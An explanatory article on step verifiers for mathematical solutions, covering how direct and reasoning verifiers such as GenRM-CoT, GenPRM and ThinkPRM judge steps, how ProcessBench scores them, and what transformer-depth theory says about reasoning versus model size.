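# Reasoning verifiers as a substitute for larger verifiers

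## What are step verifiers, and what would it mean to replace size with reasoning?

A verifier is a language model that judges whether a solution to a problem is correct, without seeing the right answer. The solution usually comes from another language model, the generator, which works through the problem in writing. A step verifier judges each step of that work as well as the result; many papers call it a process reward model, or PRM. Researchers have tested step verifiers mainly on mathematics, because a wrong step is easier to define in a calculation or a proof than in, say, a legal argument.

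Larger models tend to make better verifiers, but they cost more to run. Some verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so they can write more reasoning for a hard step without being any larger. Whether this lets a small verifier replace a larger one depends a good deal on what counts as replacing it.

### Judging an answer and judging a step

The cheapest check on a solution compares its final answer with an answer key. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted two kinds of failure separately: solutions with a wrong final answer, and solutions that reach the right answer through at least one wrong step. An answer key cannot catch a wrong step that happens to end in the right place. Such steps are common on hard problems. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had mathematicians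 read solutions with correct final answers, the readers found an error in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad set. (They counted a missing justification as an error, which accounts for some of the second figure.)

An invented example shows what a step label is. Ana buys 8 pens at 3 dollars each, gets a quarter off the total and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? A generator writes:

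- Step 0: The pens cost 8 × 3 = 24 dollars.
- Step 1: A quarter of 24 is 6, so the discount is 6 dollars.
- Step 2: Ana therefore pays 24 + 6 = 30 dollars.
- Step 3: Her change is 50 − 30 = 20 dollars.

Steps 0 and 1 are correct. Step 2 adds the discount instead of subtracting it, so it is the first wrong step, and the label for the whole solution is 2. (The right answer is 32 dollars.) Step 3 is harder to label because its subtraction is correct but starts from a wrong total. Zheng and colleagues consider it ambiguous whether such later steps are correct, and ask only for the earliest error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) were stricter, like a competition marker, and counted every step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong.

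Now suppose the last line had read 50 − 30 = 32. The second error cancels the first, so the final answer is right and the solution would pass a check against an answer key, but a step verifier should still output "2".

### More parameters, or more computation per verdict

A direct verifier scores a solution without writing out any reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that predicts a single token after each step, and one pass over the whole solution gives the probability that each step is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 to locate the error. The first step that scores below it counts as the error, and a solution with no step below it counts as correct. For Ana's pens, the scores might be 0.97, 0.94, 0.21 and 0.35, which would point to step 2.

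A reasoning verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), the model receives the problem and the numbered steps, writes a chain of thought (the verification chain) that goes through the steps, and ends with the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. On the pen problem, the chain might include the calculation 24 − 6 = 18 and a statement that the solution has 30 instead. Papers usually call these models generative verifiers.

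A developer can make a verifier stronger in two ways. One is to give it more parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model, which generally gives it more knowledge and more calculation on every token it reads or writes. The other is to keep the model as it is and let it compute for longer on each solution. The computation spent on judging solutions, rather than on training the verifier, is called verifier compute. A direct verifier has almost no room to increase it. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model spends a fixed amount of computation on a given solution. A reasoning verifier can write a longer chain, or write several chains independently and combine their verdicts by vote or by average. Papers write the combined verdict of K chains as Maj@K.

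### From ranking answers to locating errors

The idea that checking might substitute for size is as old as trained verifiers for language models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each grade-school problem and kept the one that a verifier scored highest, a procedure now called best-of-N. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as making the generator thirty times larger would have. Their verifier learned only from final answers, so its training data marked flawed solutions as correct if they happened to reach the right answer. A small verifier still worked well with a large generator, so they suspected that it relied on fairly coarse heuristics and did little real checking. Lightman and colleagues instead trained a verifier on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps, which they published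 as the dataset PRM800K. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Best-of-N with this verifier solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and beat a verifier trained on final answers alone.

Interest in step verifiers has since grown because answer keys exist only for problems whose answers somebody already knows. A long proof has no short final answer to compare, and as Pandit and colleagues argue, human experts cannot read every attempt that a model makes during training. Even experts can struggle to check difficult work. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find errors, yet they hesitated so much over olympiad solutions that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. If models that solve problems outgrow the people and models that check them,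 the checkers will have to improve too. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. One response is to train ever larger checkers, but the largest models available may be the ones that need checking. Another is to let a checker of modest size think for longer, which is attractive to the extent that the thinking finds the errors.

Best-of-N is a poor way to find that out. A verifier can pick the best of 100 solutions without locating the errors in the other 99, and its result depends heavily on which generator wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues raised this objection and built a test of error location to avoid the problem.

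### ProcessBench and its F1 score

*ProcessBench* holds 3,400 solutions to problems from four public collections. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and human experts marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. The verifier must give the number of that step, or −1 if no step is wrong. The table shows the counts from Zheng and colleagues and the average solution lengths that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured in *Reasoning Jury*.

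| Subset | Level | Solutions with a wrong step | Solutions with none | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 207 | 193 | 264 |
| MATH | competition | 594 | 406 | 510 |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 661 | 339 | 759 |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 759 | 241 | 755 |

Three experts had to agree on each label. If the first three did not, Zheng and colleagues brought in a fourth and then a fifth, and they discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions for this reason. The benchmark therefore leans towards errors that experts can agree on, and Zheng and colleagues concede that some labels on the olympiad problems may still be wrong.

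The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. Take a made-up test with 200 flawed solutions and 100 correct ones. On the flawed solutions a verifier names the exact first wrong step 120 times, names some other step 30 times, and finds nothing wrong 50 times. Its accuracy there is 120/200, or 60%. It accepts 90 of the 100 correct solutions, which is 90%. Then

F1 = (2 × 60 × 90) / (60 + 90) = 10,800 / 150 = 72.

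The 30 solutions with the wrong location count as failures, although the verifier was right to reject them. Someone who only wanted to know which solutions to accept would instead report a true positive rate of 90% (the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts) and a true negative rate of 75% (the share of incorrect solutions it rejects, here 150 of 200). Pandit and colleagues apply the same two rates to single steps.

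The harmonic mean is there to punish a lopsided verifier. One small model that Zheng and colleagues prompted as a verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, accepted every correct GSM8K solution but found the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones. An ordinary average would give it a respectable 58. Its F1 is 26.8. (The name is a little unfortunate. In most of machine learning, F1 combines precision and recall, and Pandit and colleagues use the name "Balanced F1" for the *ProcessBench* version to avoid the confusion.)

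Papers usually quote the plain average of the four subset scores, so the 400 grade-school solutions count as much as the 1,000 from each of the other collections. Researchers still report results on the benchmark, but Wang and colleagues consider two of its four tiers effectively saturated and warn that a verifier's training data may include the problems and their standard solutions. On a subset where every decent verifier scores close to the maximum, a small model and a large one will tie because hardly any errors are left to separate them, so a tie on OlympiadBench or Omni-MATH is more informative.

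### Three things that "substitute" can mean

The claim that a small reasoning verifier can replace a larger direct one can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The weakest reading is equal score: the small verifier, once it reasons, reaches the same average F1. Benchmark tables speak to this directly.

A stricter requirement is that the small verifier reach that score using no more computation, money, or time than the large one. Its smaller size doesn't guarantee this, because a small model that writes thousands of tokens about every solution can easily use more computation than a large model that reads the solution once.

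Then there is recovery, which concerns particular steps. Some steps fool the small verifier when it answers at once and do not fool the larger one. Call these the gap steps, since they are what the extra parameters were buying. If reasoning truly replaces size, the small verifier should get the gap steps right once it reasons. The recovery rate measures how far it does:

recovery rate = (gap steps that the small verifier judges rightly after reasoning) / (all gap steps).

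The measure is not a standard one in the literature, but it is what a person wants to know before retiring the larger model.

Equal score does not imply recovery. Take 100 wrong steps. The small direct verifier catches 60 of them. The large one catches the same 60 and 20 more, so there are 20 gap steps, and another 20 that neither verifier catches. Now the small verifier reasons, and it too catches 80. Which 80? The total is compatible with very different answers:

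| Wrong steps | Number | Full recovery | Half recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both direct verifiers catch them | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the large one catches them (the gap) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither catches them | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Caught by the small verifier after reasoning | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Recovery rate | | 100% | 50% | 0% |

In the "full recovery" column, reasoning lets the small verifier catch the same errors that the extra parameters would. In the "no recovery" column, it lets the small verifier catch 20 errors that the large direct verifier misses, but none of the 20 that the extra parameters add. Replacing the large verifier with the small one because their totals are equal would let the second 20 through. Running both would be better, since together they catch all 100.

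Burns and colleagues (2023) defined a related measure, "performance gap recovered", for research on training strong models with weak supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it as the improvement over the weak model's score divided by the difference between the weak score and the strong ceiling. With the totals above, that is (80 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 100%, in all three columns, because the measure compares totals regardless of which items make them up.

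A high enough average does guarantee a minimum recovery rate. If the reasoning verifier caught 95 of the 100 steps, at least 15 of those must be gap steps, because the other two groups contain only 80, so its recovery rate would be at least 75%. But scores that high are most likely on easy material, where there may be few gap steps.

The recovery rate is incomplete too, because it ignores steps that the small verifier judges correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. This can happen when a long chain of reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct verdict. The rate is also easy to inflate. In the example, which covers only wrong steps, a verifier that rejects everything catches all 20 gap steps, and one that tosses a coin catches about 10. But a small verifier can also reject a correct step that the larger one accepts, and a verifier that rejects everything recovers none of those.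 The rate therefore needs to be calculated separately for wrong and correct steps, and reported with a count of the correct verdicts that became wrong after reasoning. This requires verdicts from three verifiers (small and direct, small and reasoning, large and direct) on the same steps, which a table of average scores does not contain.

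## How does a verifier reason before it judges a step?

A direct verifier and a reasoning verifier can share the same underlying model, and both can end with "Yes" or "No", but the reasoning verifier writes out its reasoning first. Reasoning verifiers differ in how much of the solution each verdict covers, whether they can run code, and what counted as a correct verdict during training.

### Scores without written reasoning

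The usual direct verifier is a classifier. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, built one by setting aside a special token in a language model's vocabulary. After reading the problem x and the solution y, the model assigns this token a raw number z, which a standard function converts into a score between 0 and 1:

r(x, y) = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score r represents the probability that the solution is correct. Training on labeled solutions adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log r for a correct solution and −log(1 − r) for an incorrect one.

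A step classifier uses the same loss function for every step. In the pen problem, step 2 was wrong and its invented score was 0.21, so the loss is −log 0.79, or about 0.24 with natural logarithms. A score of 0.9 would have given a loss of 2.30. The loss depends only on the score and the label, so the classifier gets no explanation of why a step is wrong.

A variant drops the special token and asks a question instead. Zhang and colleagues append "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the solution and train the model to continue with the right word, using the same next-word prediction that trains it on any other text. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes":

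r(x, y) = P(Yes | x, y, q)

q is the question, and everything to the right of the bar is text already in the model's context. Using the probability rather than just the more likely word preserves the difference between a confident "Yes" and a doubtful one. A step verifier can work the same way, with one "Yes" or "No" per step.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this variant picked out correct solutions about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so the change alone gains little. But it makes the verdict an ordinary word in the model's output, so the model can write out its reasoning first.

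### GenRM-CoT: write a chain, then answer

The reasoning version, GenRM-CoT (the last three letters stand for "chain of thought"), works as follows.

1. The model receives the problem, the solution and the instruction "Let's verify step by step", abbreviated here to i.
2. It writes a verification chain v. It picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so a second run can produce a different chain.
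3. The question q follows, and the score is again the probability of "Yes", which now depends on the chain as well:

r(x, y) = P(Yes | x, y, i, v, q)

Chains that differ can lead to different scores for the same solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K chains, 32 unless they state otherwise, and average:

r_K(x, y) = (1/K) × [P(Yes | x, y, i, v₁, q) + … + P(Yes | x, y, i, v_K, q)]

They call this majority voting, but it takes the mean of the probabilities, which can give a different verdict from a vote. If three chains end with probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40, a vote rejects the solution, while the mean of 0.58 accepts it. This should seldom happen when each probability is close to 0 or 1, and Khalifa and colleagues found that scores read from words like "yes" and "no" tend to fall there.

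As K grows, the mean approaches the verifier's overall probability of accepting the solution across all the chains it might write. Averaging removes the randomness of relying on a single chain, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the chains share.

For each step, many of the chains copy the step, give an "Expected Answer", and then give a verdict. The heading comes from the training chains, which Zhang and colleagues had a larger model write while it could see a correct solution labelled "Expected Answer". The verifier never sees a reference solution, in training or afterwards, but it has learned to write the heading and fill it in with its own working.

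To do that it has to be able to solve the step, at least roughly. Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier to write correct solutions as well as to check them, by adding the two losses:

total loss = verification loss + λ × solution-writing loss

With λ at 1/4, the value chosen for grade-school mathematics, the verifier judged better than one trained on verification alone. Larger values made its judgments worse.

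### Recomputing one line of algebra

One published example shows what a verifier's written reasoning can add. The problem gives a line as x = 8 + 2t, y = −1 + 3t and asks for its slope m and intercept b. The solution eliminates t correctly but then makes a mistake in simplifying. The table shows this solution alongside a chain of reasoning from GenRM-CoT.

| Step | The solution | Working in the verification chain | Verdict on the step |
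|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 8 + 2t, y = −1 + 3t | the same two equations | Yes |
| 2 | t = (x − 8)/2 | the same | Yes |
| 3 | y = −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 = 3x/2 − 23/2 | −1 + (3x − 24)/2 = −1 + 3x/2 − 12 = 3x/2 − 13 | No |
| 4 | m = 3/2, b = −23/2 | m = 3/2, b = −13 | No |

The wrong line looks plausible because its slope is right and its intercept is the kind of fraction one would expect, though it is −11.5 and should be −13. The classifier gave the solution a score of 0.827. In its chain, the reasoning verifier works through the same expression in three small steps. It multiplies out the bracket, splits the fraction, and adds −1 and −12 to get −13. Both verifiers had learned to judge solutions only from grade-school word problems, so neither had been trained to check this kind of algebra.

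The mean over GenRM-CoT's chains was 0.438. With a threshold of 0.5 that is a rejection, so the reasoning verifier is right where the classifier is wrong, but only just. Zhang and colleagues do not give the scores of the single chains. Still, 14 acceptances out of 32 make 0.4375, which rounds to the published figure. If each chain ended close to 0 or 1, then about 14 of them accepted the faulty algebra and about 18 rejected it. (Thirty-two hesitant chains with scores around 0.44 would produce the same mean. The printed chain, which marks two steps wrong and ends in a plain "No", does not look like one of those.)

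On that reading, a single chain would have had a roughly 44% chance of accepting the solution. If the long-run rejection rate is also 18 in 32, even a fresh set of 32 chains would give a majority for the wrong verdict about one time in five, and a tie about one time in nine.

This matters less for best-of-N, where the verifier only has to rank the faulty solution below a correct one, and a fall from 0.827 to 0.438 makes that much more likely. It matters more for deciding whether a particular step is right, because the verifier may well fail to repeat the good result in the printed chain.

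### Chains about steps, labels for whole solutions

Zhang and colleagues trained GenRM-CoT on labels for whole solutions, although the chain in the table looks like the work of a step verifier. A chain qualified for training if its last word matched the solution's label. Nobody checked the verdicts on individual steps, so a chain that located the error in the wrong step could still qualify.

In another of the published examples, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem asks what percentage of her time she spent editing. The solution correctly adds up the total as 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12% instead of 20%. The classifier's score was 0.84 and the mean over the trained verifier's chains was 0.25, so the reasoning verifier rejects a solution that the classifier accepts. But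 the printed chain also marks the sum as incorrect, on the grounds that the solution should have converted the minutes first, even though the chain's own conversion gives the same 7.5 hours. *ProcessBench* would count that chain as a failure, because the first step it rejects is correct.

In a third example, about a shop that offers a free scoop of ice cream with every two, the verifier calculates a total of six scoops, gives 4 as the expected answer in the next line, and rejects the solution's answer of 3. The rejection is correct, but the stated reason is muddled. A test that scores only the verdict on the whole solution cannot distinguish this kind of reasoning from sound reasoning.

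Khalifa and colleagues measured the effect of missing step labels by training two versions of their smallest verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters. One learned from 65,000 chains in which every step verdict matched the step's label. The other learned from 128,000 chains in which only the last verdict had to match the correctness of the solution's final answer. The second version was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions to competition problems, despite having almost twice as many training chains. The result covers only one small model and one kind of use, but it fits the examples. Training that rewards only the last verdict leaves the earlier verdicts unreliable, and a step verifier needs to get those right.

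### GenPRM: a verdict after each step, with code

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the verifier judge each step rather than the whole solution. The verifier receives the solution one step at a time and follows the routine below for each step.

1. It writes an analysis of the step in words.
2. It writes a short Python program that tests whatever in the step a program can test.
3. A separate system runs the program and inserts the output into the text.
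4. The verifier reads the output, continues writing if there is something to sort out, and gives its verdict on the step.

Let s_t stand for the problem together with all the steps before step t, and a_t for step t itself. Let v_t be the analysis and code that the verifier writes about step t (the paper's word is "rationale"), and f_t the output of the code. The score for the step is then

r_t = P(Yes | s_t, a_t, v₁ … v_t, f₁ … f_t)

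The formula includes the analyses of all earlier steps, so if the verifier works out a quantity while checking step 2, it can reuse the value at step 5. A mistake in an early analysis also stays in the text and can affect later verdicts. The formula leaves out the solution's later steps, so GenPRM has to judge step 2 without access to step 6, even if step 2 leads to nonsense there. This makes the method suitable for unfinished solutions.

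To use several attempts, Zhao and colleagues let the verifier go through the solution K times. Each pass keeps its own record of analyses and code outputs, and the score for step t is the mean over the passes:

r_t = (1/K) × [r_t from pass 1 + … + r_t from pass K]

The verifier marks a step as wrong if the mean probability across passes is below 0.5. Suppose that three passes through the pen problem gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.95 that step 2 is correct. The mean is 0.36, so the verifier rejects the step even though one pass missed the error.

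In one published case, running code exposes an error in a step that GenPRM's written analysis accepts. The problem is to simplify cos 54° cos 4° − cos 36° cos 86°. The solution's first step replaces cos 86° with sin 2°, citing the rule that cos(90° − x) equals sin x. The rule is correct, but 90 − 86 is 4, so the replacement should have been sin 4°. The written analysis repeats the error, stating that 86° is 90° − 2°. GenPRM's program then compares the two values and shows that they are not equal.

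The verifier first writes that the mismatch comes from the exact, symbolic form of the comparison and that the numbers do agree. A second program, which it writes to compare them numerically, also outputs "False". The verifier then writes out the two values, about 0.0698 and 0.0349. It restates the wrong identity once more before arriving at sin 4° and rejecting the step. Without the code, the verdict would presumably have been "Yes", because the analysis had accepted the step before the first program ran.

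A model cannot simply make a program's output agree with what it has written, as it can with further text. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of how reasoning models obtain feedback, warn that automatic feedback is more prone to shared errors the less it depends on independent evidence. Code gives GenPRM some evidence that is partly independent, because the model still chooses what to test. If the program leaves out the doubtful part of a step, it will not expose the error there.

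GenPRM can also judge a step from the analysis alone. In a second published case, about an ellipse, the solution incorrectly rewrites 9 − 9/4 as 27/4 − 9/4, and the analysis corrects 27/4 to 36/4 without any code. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of GenPRM's improvement over direct scoring to the written analysis and a smaller part to the code.

The meaning of a "Yes" also differs a little from one design to another, because it depends on the labels used in training. Zhao and colleagues did not have people label the steps. They had a model complete each solution many times, once from the point just before a step and once from the point just after it, and compared how often the completions reached the right answer:

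relative progress = (success rate after the step) / (success rate before the step)

A step counted as correct if this ratio was at least 0.8. If 60% of completions succeed before a step and 45% after it, the ratio is 0.75 and the label is "No". A simpler, common rule accepts a step if any completion from it succeeds, but a capable model often recovers from a wrong step, which this rule then labels as correct. The ratio can instead reject a valid step that leads into a harder line of argument. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed these problems by having a larger model judge the steps as well. They discarded every solution on which the two methods disagreed at any step, which removed about half of the data. The remaining solutions should be the clearer cases, in which the larger model found no error in a step labelled "Yes" and the step did little to reduce the chance of success.

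### ThinkPRM: one long chain for the whole solution

Khalifa and colleagues instead built their verifier, ThinkPRM, from reasoning models, which already write long passages of working before they answer a question, often revisiting earlier work and changing approach. ThinkPRM reads all the available steps and writes a single chain of reasoning about them, labeling each step "correct" or "incorrect" as it goes.

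In one published example, a solution calculates the surface area of a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. The first step calculates the surface area of the whole block as 2(8 + 8 + 4) = 40. ThinkPRM repeats the calculation and labels the step correct. The second step claims that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones. ThinkPRM writes "Wait a minute, is this accurate?", describes the geometry, considers another view of the solid, and labels this step correct too. After the last label, it raises the same doubt again and resolves it the same way.

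ThinkPRM's reasoning about a step has no fixed length and can run from two lines for a routine calculation to several paragraphs for a doubtful claim. ThinkPRM can also return to an earlier step and use later ones to help judge it, because it sees the whole solution from the start, whereas GenPRM judges each step before seeing the next. However, ThinkPRM has no code to run, so any rechecking depends on the same model that made the first judgment.

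The labels in the chain give the location of the first error. To get a score for the whole solution, Khalifa and colleagues add the question "Is the solution correct?" at the end of the chain and compare two words:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06, "no" 0.54, and the rest to other words, the score is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.54), or 0.10. The scores of several chains can be averaged, as with GenRM-CoT.

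The fine-tuning used only 1,000 chains, containing about 8,000 step labels. A larger reasoning model wrote the chains, and Khalifa and colleagues kept a chain only if it was within a length limit, labelled every step, and matched the human judgement in PRM800K on every label. This filter is much stricter than the one for GenRM-CoT, where only a single word had to be right.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples can teach a model, among other things, to carry a check through to a verdict. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted reasoning models to act as verifiers without fine-tuning them, many of the chains contained no usable verdict. Some models tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution they were given. Others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to give a usable verdict on more than half of the olympiad solutions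 before fine-tuning and on about 2% afterward. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share fell from between 13% and 19%, depending on the set of problems, to about 2%. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved on one set and got worse on the other. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method, which leaves most of the model unchanged, was not enough for it.

The form of the verdict also affects a verifier's score. Before any fine-tuning, Khalifa and colleagues tried three prompts on the 32-billion-parameter model, using the Omni-MATH solutions. Asking for a critique of each step and then a single yes or no gave an F1 score of 55.5. Asking for the number of the first wrong step before the yes or no, much like the format in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, gave 69.0, and asking for a label on every step gave 36.6. (These are apparently ordinary F1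 scores for accepting whole solutions, not the stricter *ProcessBench* version, since the random baseline is as high as 32.7.) The 14-billion-parameter model's scores varied much less, from 67.8 to 76.6. A low score from a prompted model may therefore reflect an awkward output format as much as an inability to find the errors.

When a verifier writes all its labels into a single text, it reads its earlier labels as it judges each new step. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM has labeled a step incorrect, it is more likely to label the following steps incorrect too. Its training chains offer limited help, because the model that generated them was prompted to stop at the first wrong step. This weakness hardly matters for *ProcessBench*, where only the earliest error counts. It matters more for a benchmark like *Hard2Verify*, which requires a verdict on every step, and for anyone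 who wants to know which parts of a flawed solution are still usable.

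## Why could reasoning let a small model check a step it cannot check directly?

Suppose a solution contains the step "Five letters can go into five addressed envelopes in 45 ways so that no letter is in its own envelope." The correct number is 44, but a small direct verifier scores the step 0.8 and so accepts it. The score doesn't show what went wrong. The count may take more operations in a row than the model performs before it has to answer, the model may be able to do the count but often slip, or it may never have learned a way to count such arrangements. The cause matters because a longer reasoning chain, a vote over several chains and a larger model repair different failures.

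### Too many operations for one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text, using what the previous layer computed at that position and at earlier ones. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen in the same layer, but an operation that needs another's result must happen in a later layer. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, can therefore perform many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, however long the text is.

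One way to count the letters works in sequence. If W(n) is the number of ways for n letters, then W(1) = 0, W(2) = 1, and

W(n) = (n − 1) × (W(n − 1) + W(n − 2)),

which gives 2 for three letters, 9 for four and 44 for five. A direct verifier that used this method would have to fit the whole sequence into one pass. A reasoning verifier can write down 2, then 9, then 44. Each number it writes becomes part of its input, so the next calculation starts again at the first layer.

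*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theory that makes this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. (The circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.) Under standard assumptions, everything a transformer can compute in one pass is in TC⁰, but simulating a finite-state machine probably is not. Such a machine reads symbols one at a time and moves to one of a fixed number of states after each, like a person tracking the order of five cards through a series of shuffles.

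*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer's gain from writing tokens before it answers depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input length, n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Hardly more than with none |
| About n | The final state of any finite-state machine, among other things |
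| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The construction is simple for a finite-state machine. The model writes the machine's current state as a token. On the next pass, it looks up that state and the next input symbol, works out the new state and writes it down. Each pass does one easy operation.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar contrast for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime number. These tasks resemble the steps of a mathematical solution. If a transformer's depth is fixed and its width is bounded by any polynomial in the length of the expression, then at some length no such transformer can evaluate every expression correctly in one pass. Yet five layers and a fixed width are enough at any length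 if the model writes out one operation at a time. Modulo 7, for example, (2 + 3) × (4 − 1) + 5 becomes 5 × (4 − 1) + 5, then 5 × 3 + 5, then 1 + 5, then 6. The paper describes writing out the steps as increasing the model's "effective depth", which grows with the length of the chain.

The limits on a single pass hold for every transformer that fits the definitions, whatever its training. They rest on the assumptions that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, and that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class that contains the finite-state problems. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody has proved it. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Chen and colleagues of a limit for multi-layer transformers that does not rely on such a conjecture. The results about what a chain makes possible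 rest on further idealizations. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention, the mechanism by which one position reads others, divides its weight evenly among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. They also use a slightly generalized form of normalization, the rescaling of values between layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that the way a theorist models normalization can drastically change a transformer's power.

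A direct step verifier answers after one pass, so the limits apply to it, but the work the generator has already written out can help it a lot. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that one pass can check a whole solution if each step follows by a shallow calculation from the problem and a limited number of earlier steps, because the verifier can check all the steps in parallel. If a step skips a long sequential calculation, the verifier cannot grade it without redoing that calculation. For example, if a solution listed 0, 1, 2, 9 and 45 for the letters, a direct verifier could compare each number with the two before it, but if the solution gave only the total, the verifier would have to do the whole count itself.

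Running a direct verifier several times does not solve this, since He and colleagues prove that any constant number of passes still amounts to a shallow circuit. Voting over written chains adds no depth either, because the chains run in parallel. Nine chains of 500 tokens still give at most 500 passes in a row. The verifier needs a longer chain to avoid this kind of failure.

A larger model helps to the extent that it has more layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can follow a finite-state machine over n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. The 32 layers of a typical 7-billion-parameter model are therefore enough for 64 symbols, and the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B are enough for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which match the formula only without rounding.) When Merrill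 and Sabharwal trained small transformers to track rearrangements of five objects, adding about five layers doubled the length a model could follow, while doubling the width added only about seven symbols.

So for checks of moderate length, extra layers can efficiently replace a chain of reasoning. They probably cannot replace it for every check. For instance, a model can compute the output of an arbitrary logic circuit with a chain of polynomial length, but a model without a chain cannot if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, unless another widely held conjecture is false.

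### What the theory leaves open about trained models

The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, but most steps in a solution are short. 32 layers should be more than enough to count five letters or do the subtraction in the pen problem. A trained model can still fail at these tasks, because training may not find suitable parameters even when they exist.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows how wide this gap can be. They gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the starting orientation of an object, a list of rotations, and a full description of what each rotation does to each orientation. The model had to name the final orientation, one of 60. With four rotations and its full chain of reasoning, the largest model was right 62% of the time. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler text and forced an answer, no model got above 3%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.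 A model with dozens of layers should easily be able to fit four look-ups in a row, so the failure is better evidence of what these models have learned to do in one pass than of what one pass can do. With eight rotations, the largest model's accuracy fell to 29% even with its chain.

Written steps also help on problems far too short for the theorems to apply. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2021 result in which a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of grade-school problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

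The positive theorems show that a transformer can in principle use intermediate steps, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution in the 2023 paper that it may not learn to use them well. Feng and colleagues found that small transformers can learn to do so on simple tasks. They trained models on a million examples each of arithmetic, equations and two standard programming problems. Three-layer models reached nearly perfect accuracy when the examples showed the intermediate steps. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers. However, the training data spelled out a correct procedure for every example, which is more help than a verifier gets with an olympiad proof.

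The most suggestive figures for comparing reasoning with size come from He and colleagues' test on 500 competition problems. They used four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and erased each model's reasoning chain before it answered. Without the chain, the models solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest did best. The chain added between 52 and 60 percentage points at every size, so even the weakest model must have solved at least 65% with its chain, about twice what the largest solved without one. However, the test measured solving rather than checking, and the models had learned to reason before answering. Their scores without a chain probably understate what a large model trained as a direct verifier could do.

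### Checks that the model can do but does unreliably

Many errors that a direct verifier misses take hardly any calculation to catch. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution applies the discount to a single fee and gets 8 dollars instead of 16. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the reasoning verifier's mean score across its chains was 0.0015. The classifier can surely double 10 and take off a fifth in one pass, so it more likely gave too little weight to the word "each".

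A written chain helps with such errors because the model works out the cost of the bundle on a separate line, where it can compare the result with the solution's. But the model can also make new mistakes in the chain. If it gets each operation right 98% of the time, it will get 20 operations all right only 67% of the time, unless it catches some of its mistakes. A larger model will usually make fewer mistakes per operation, with or without a chain.

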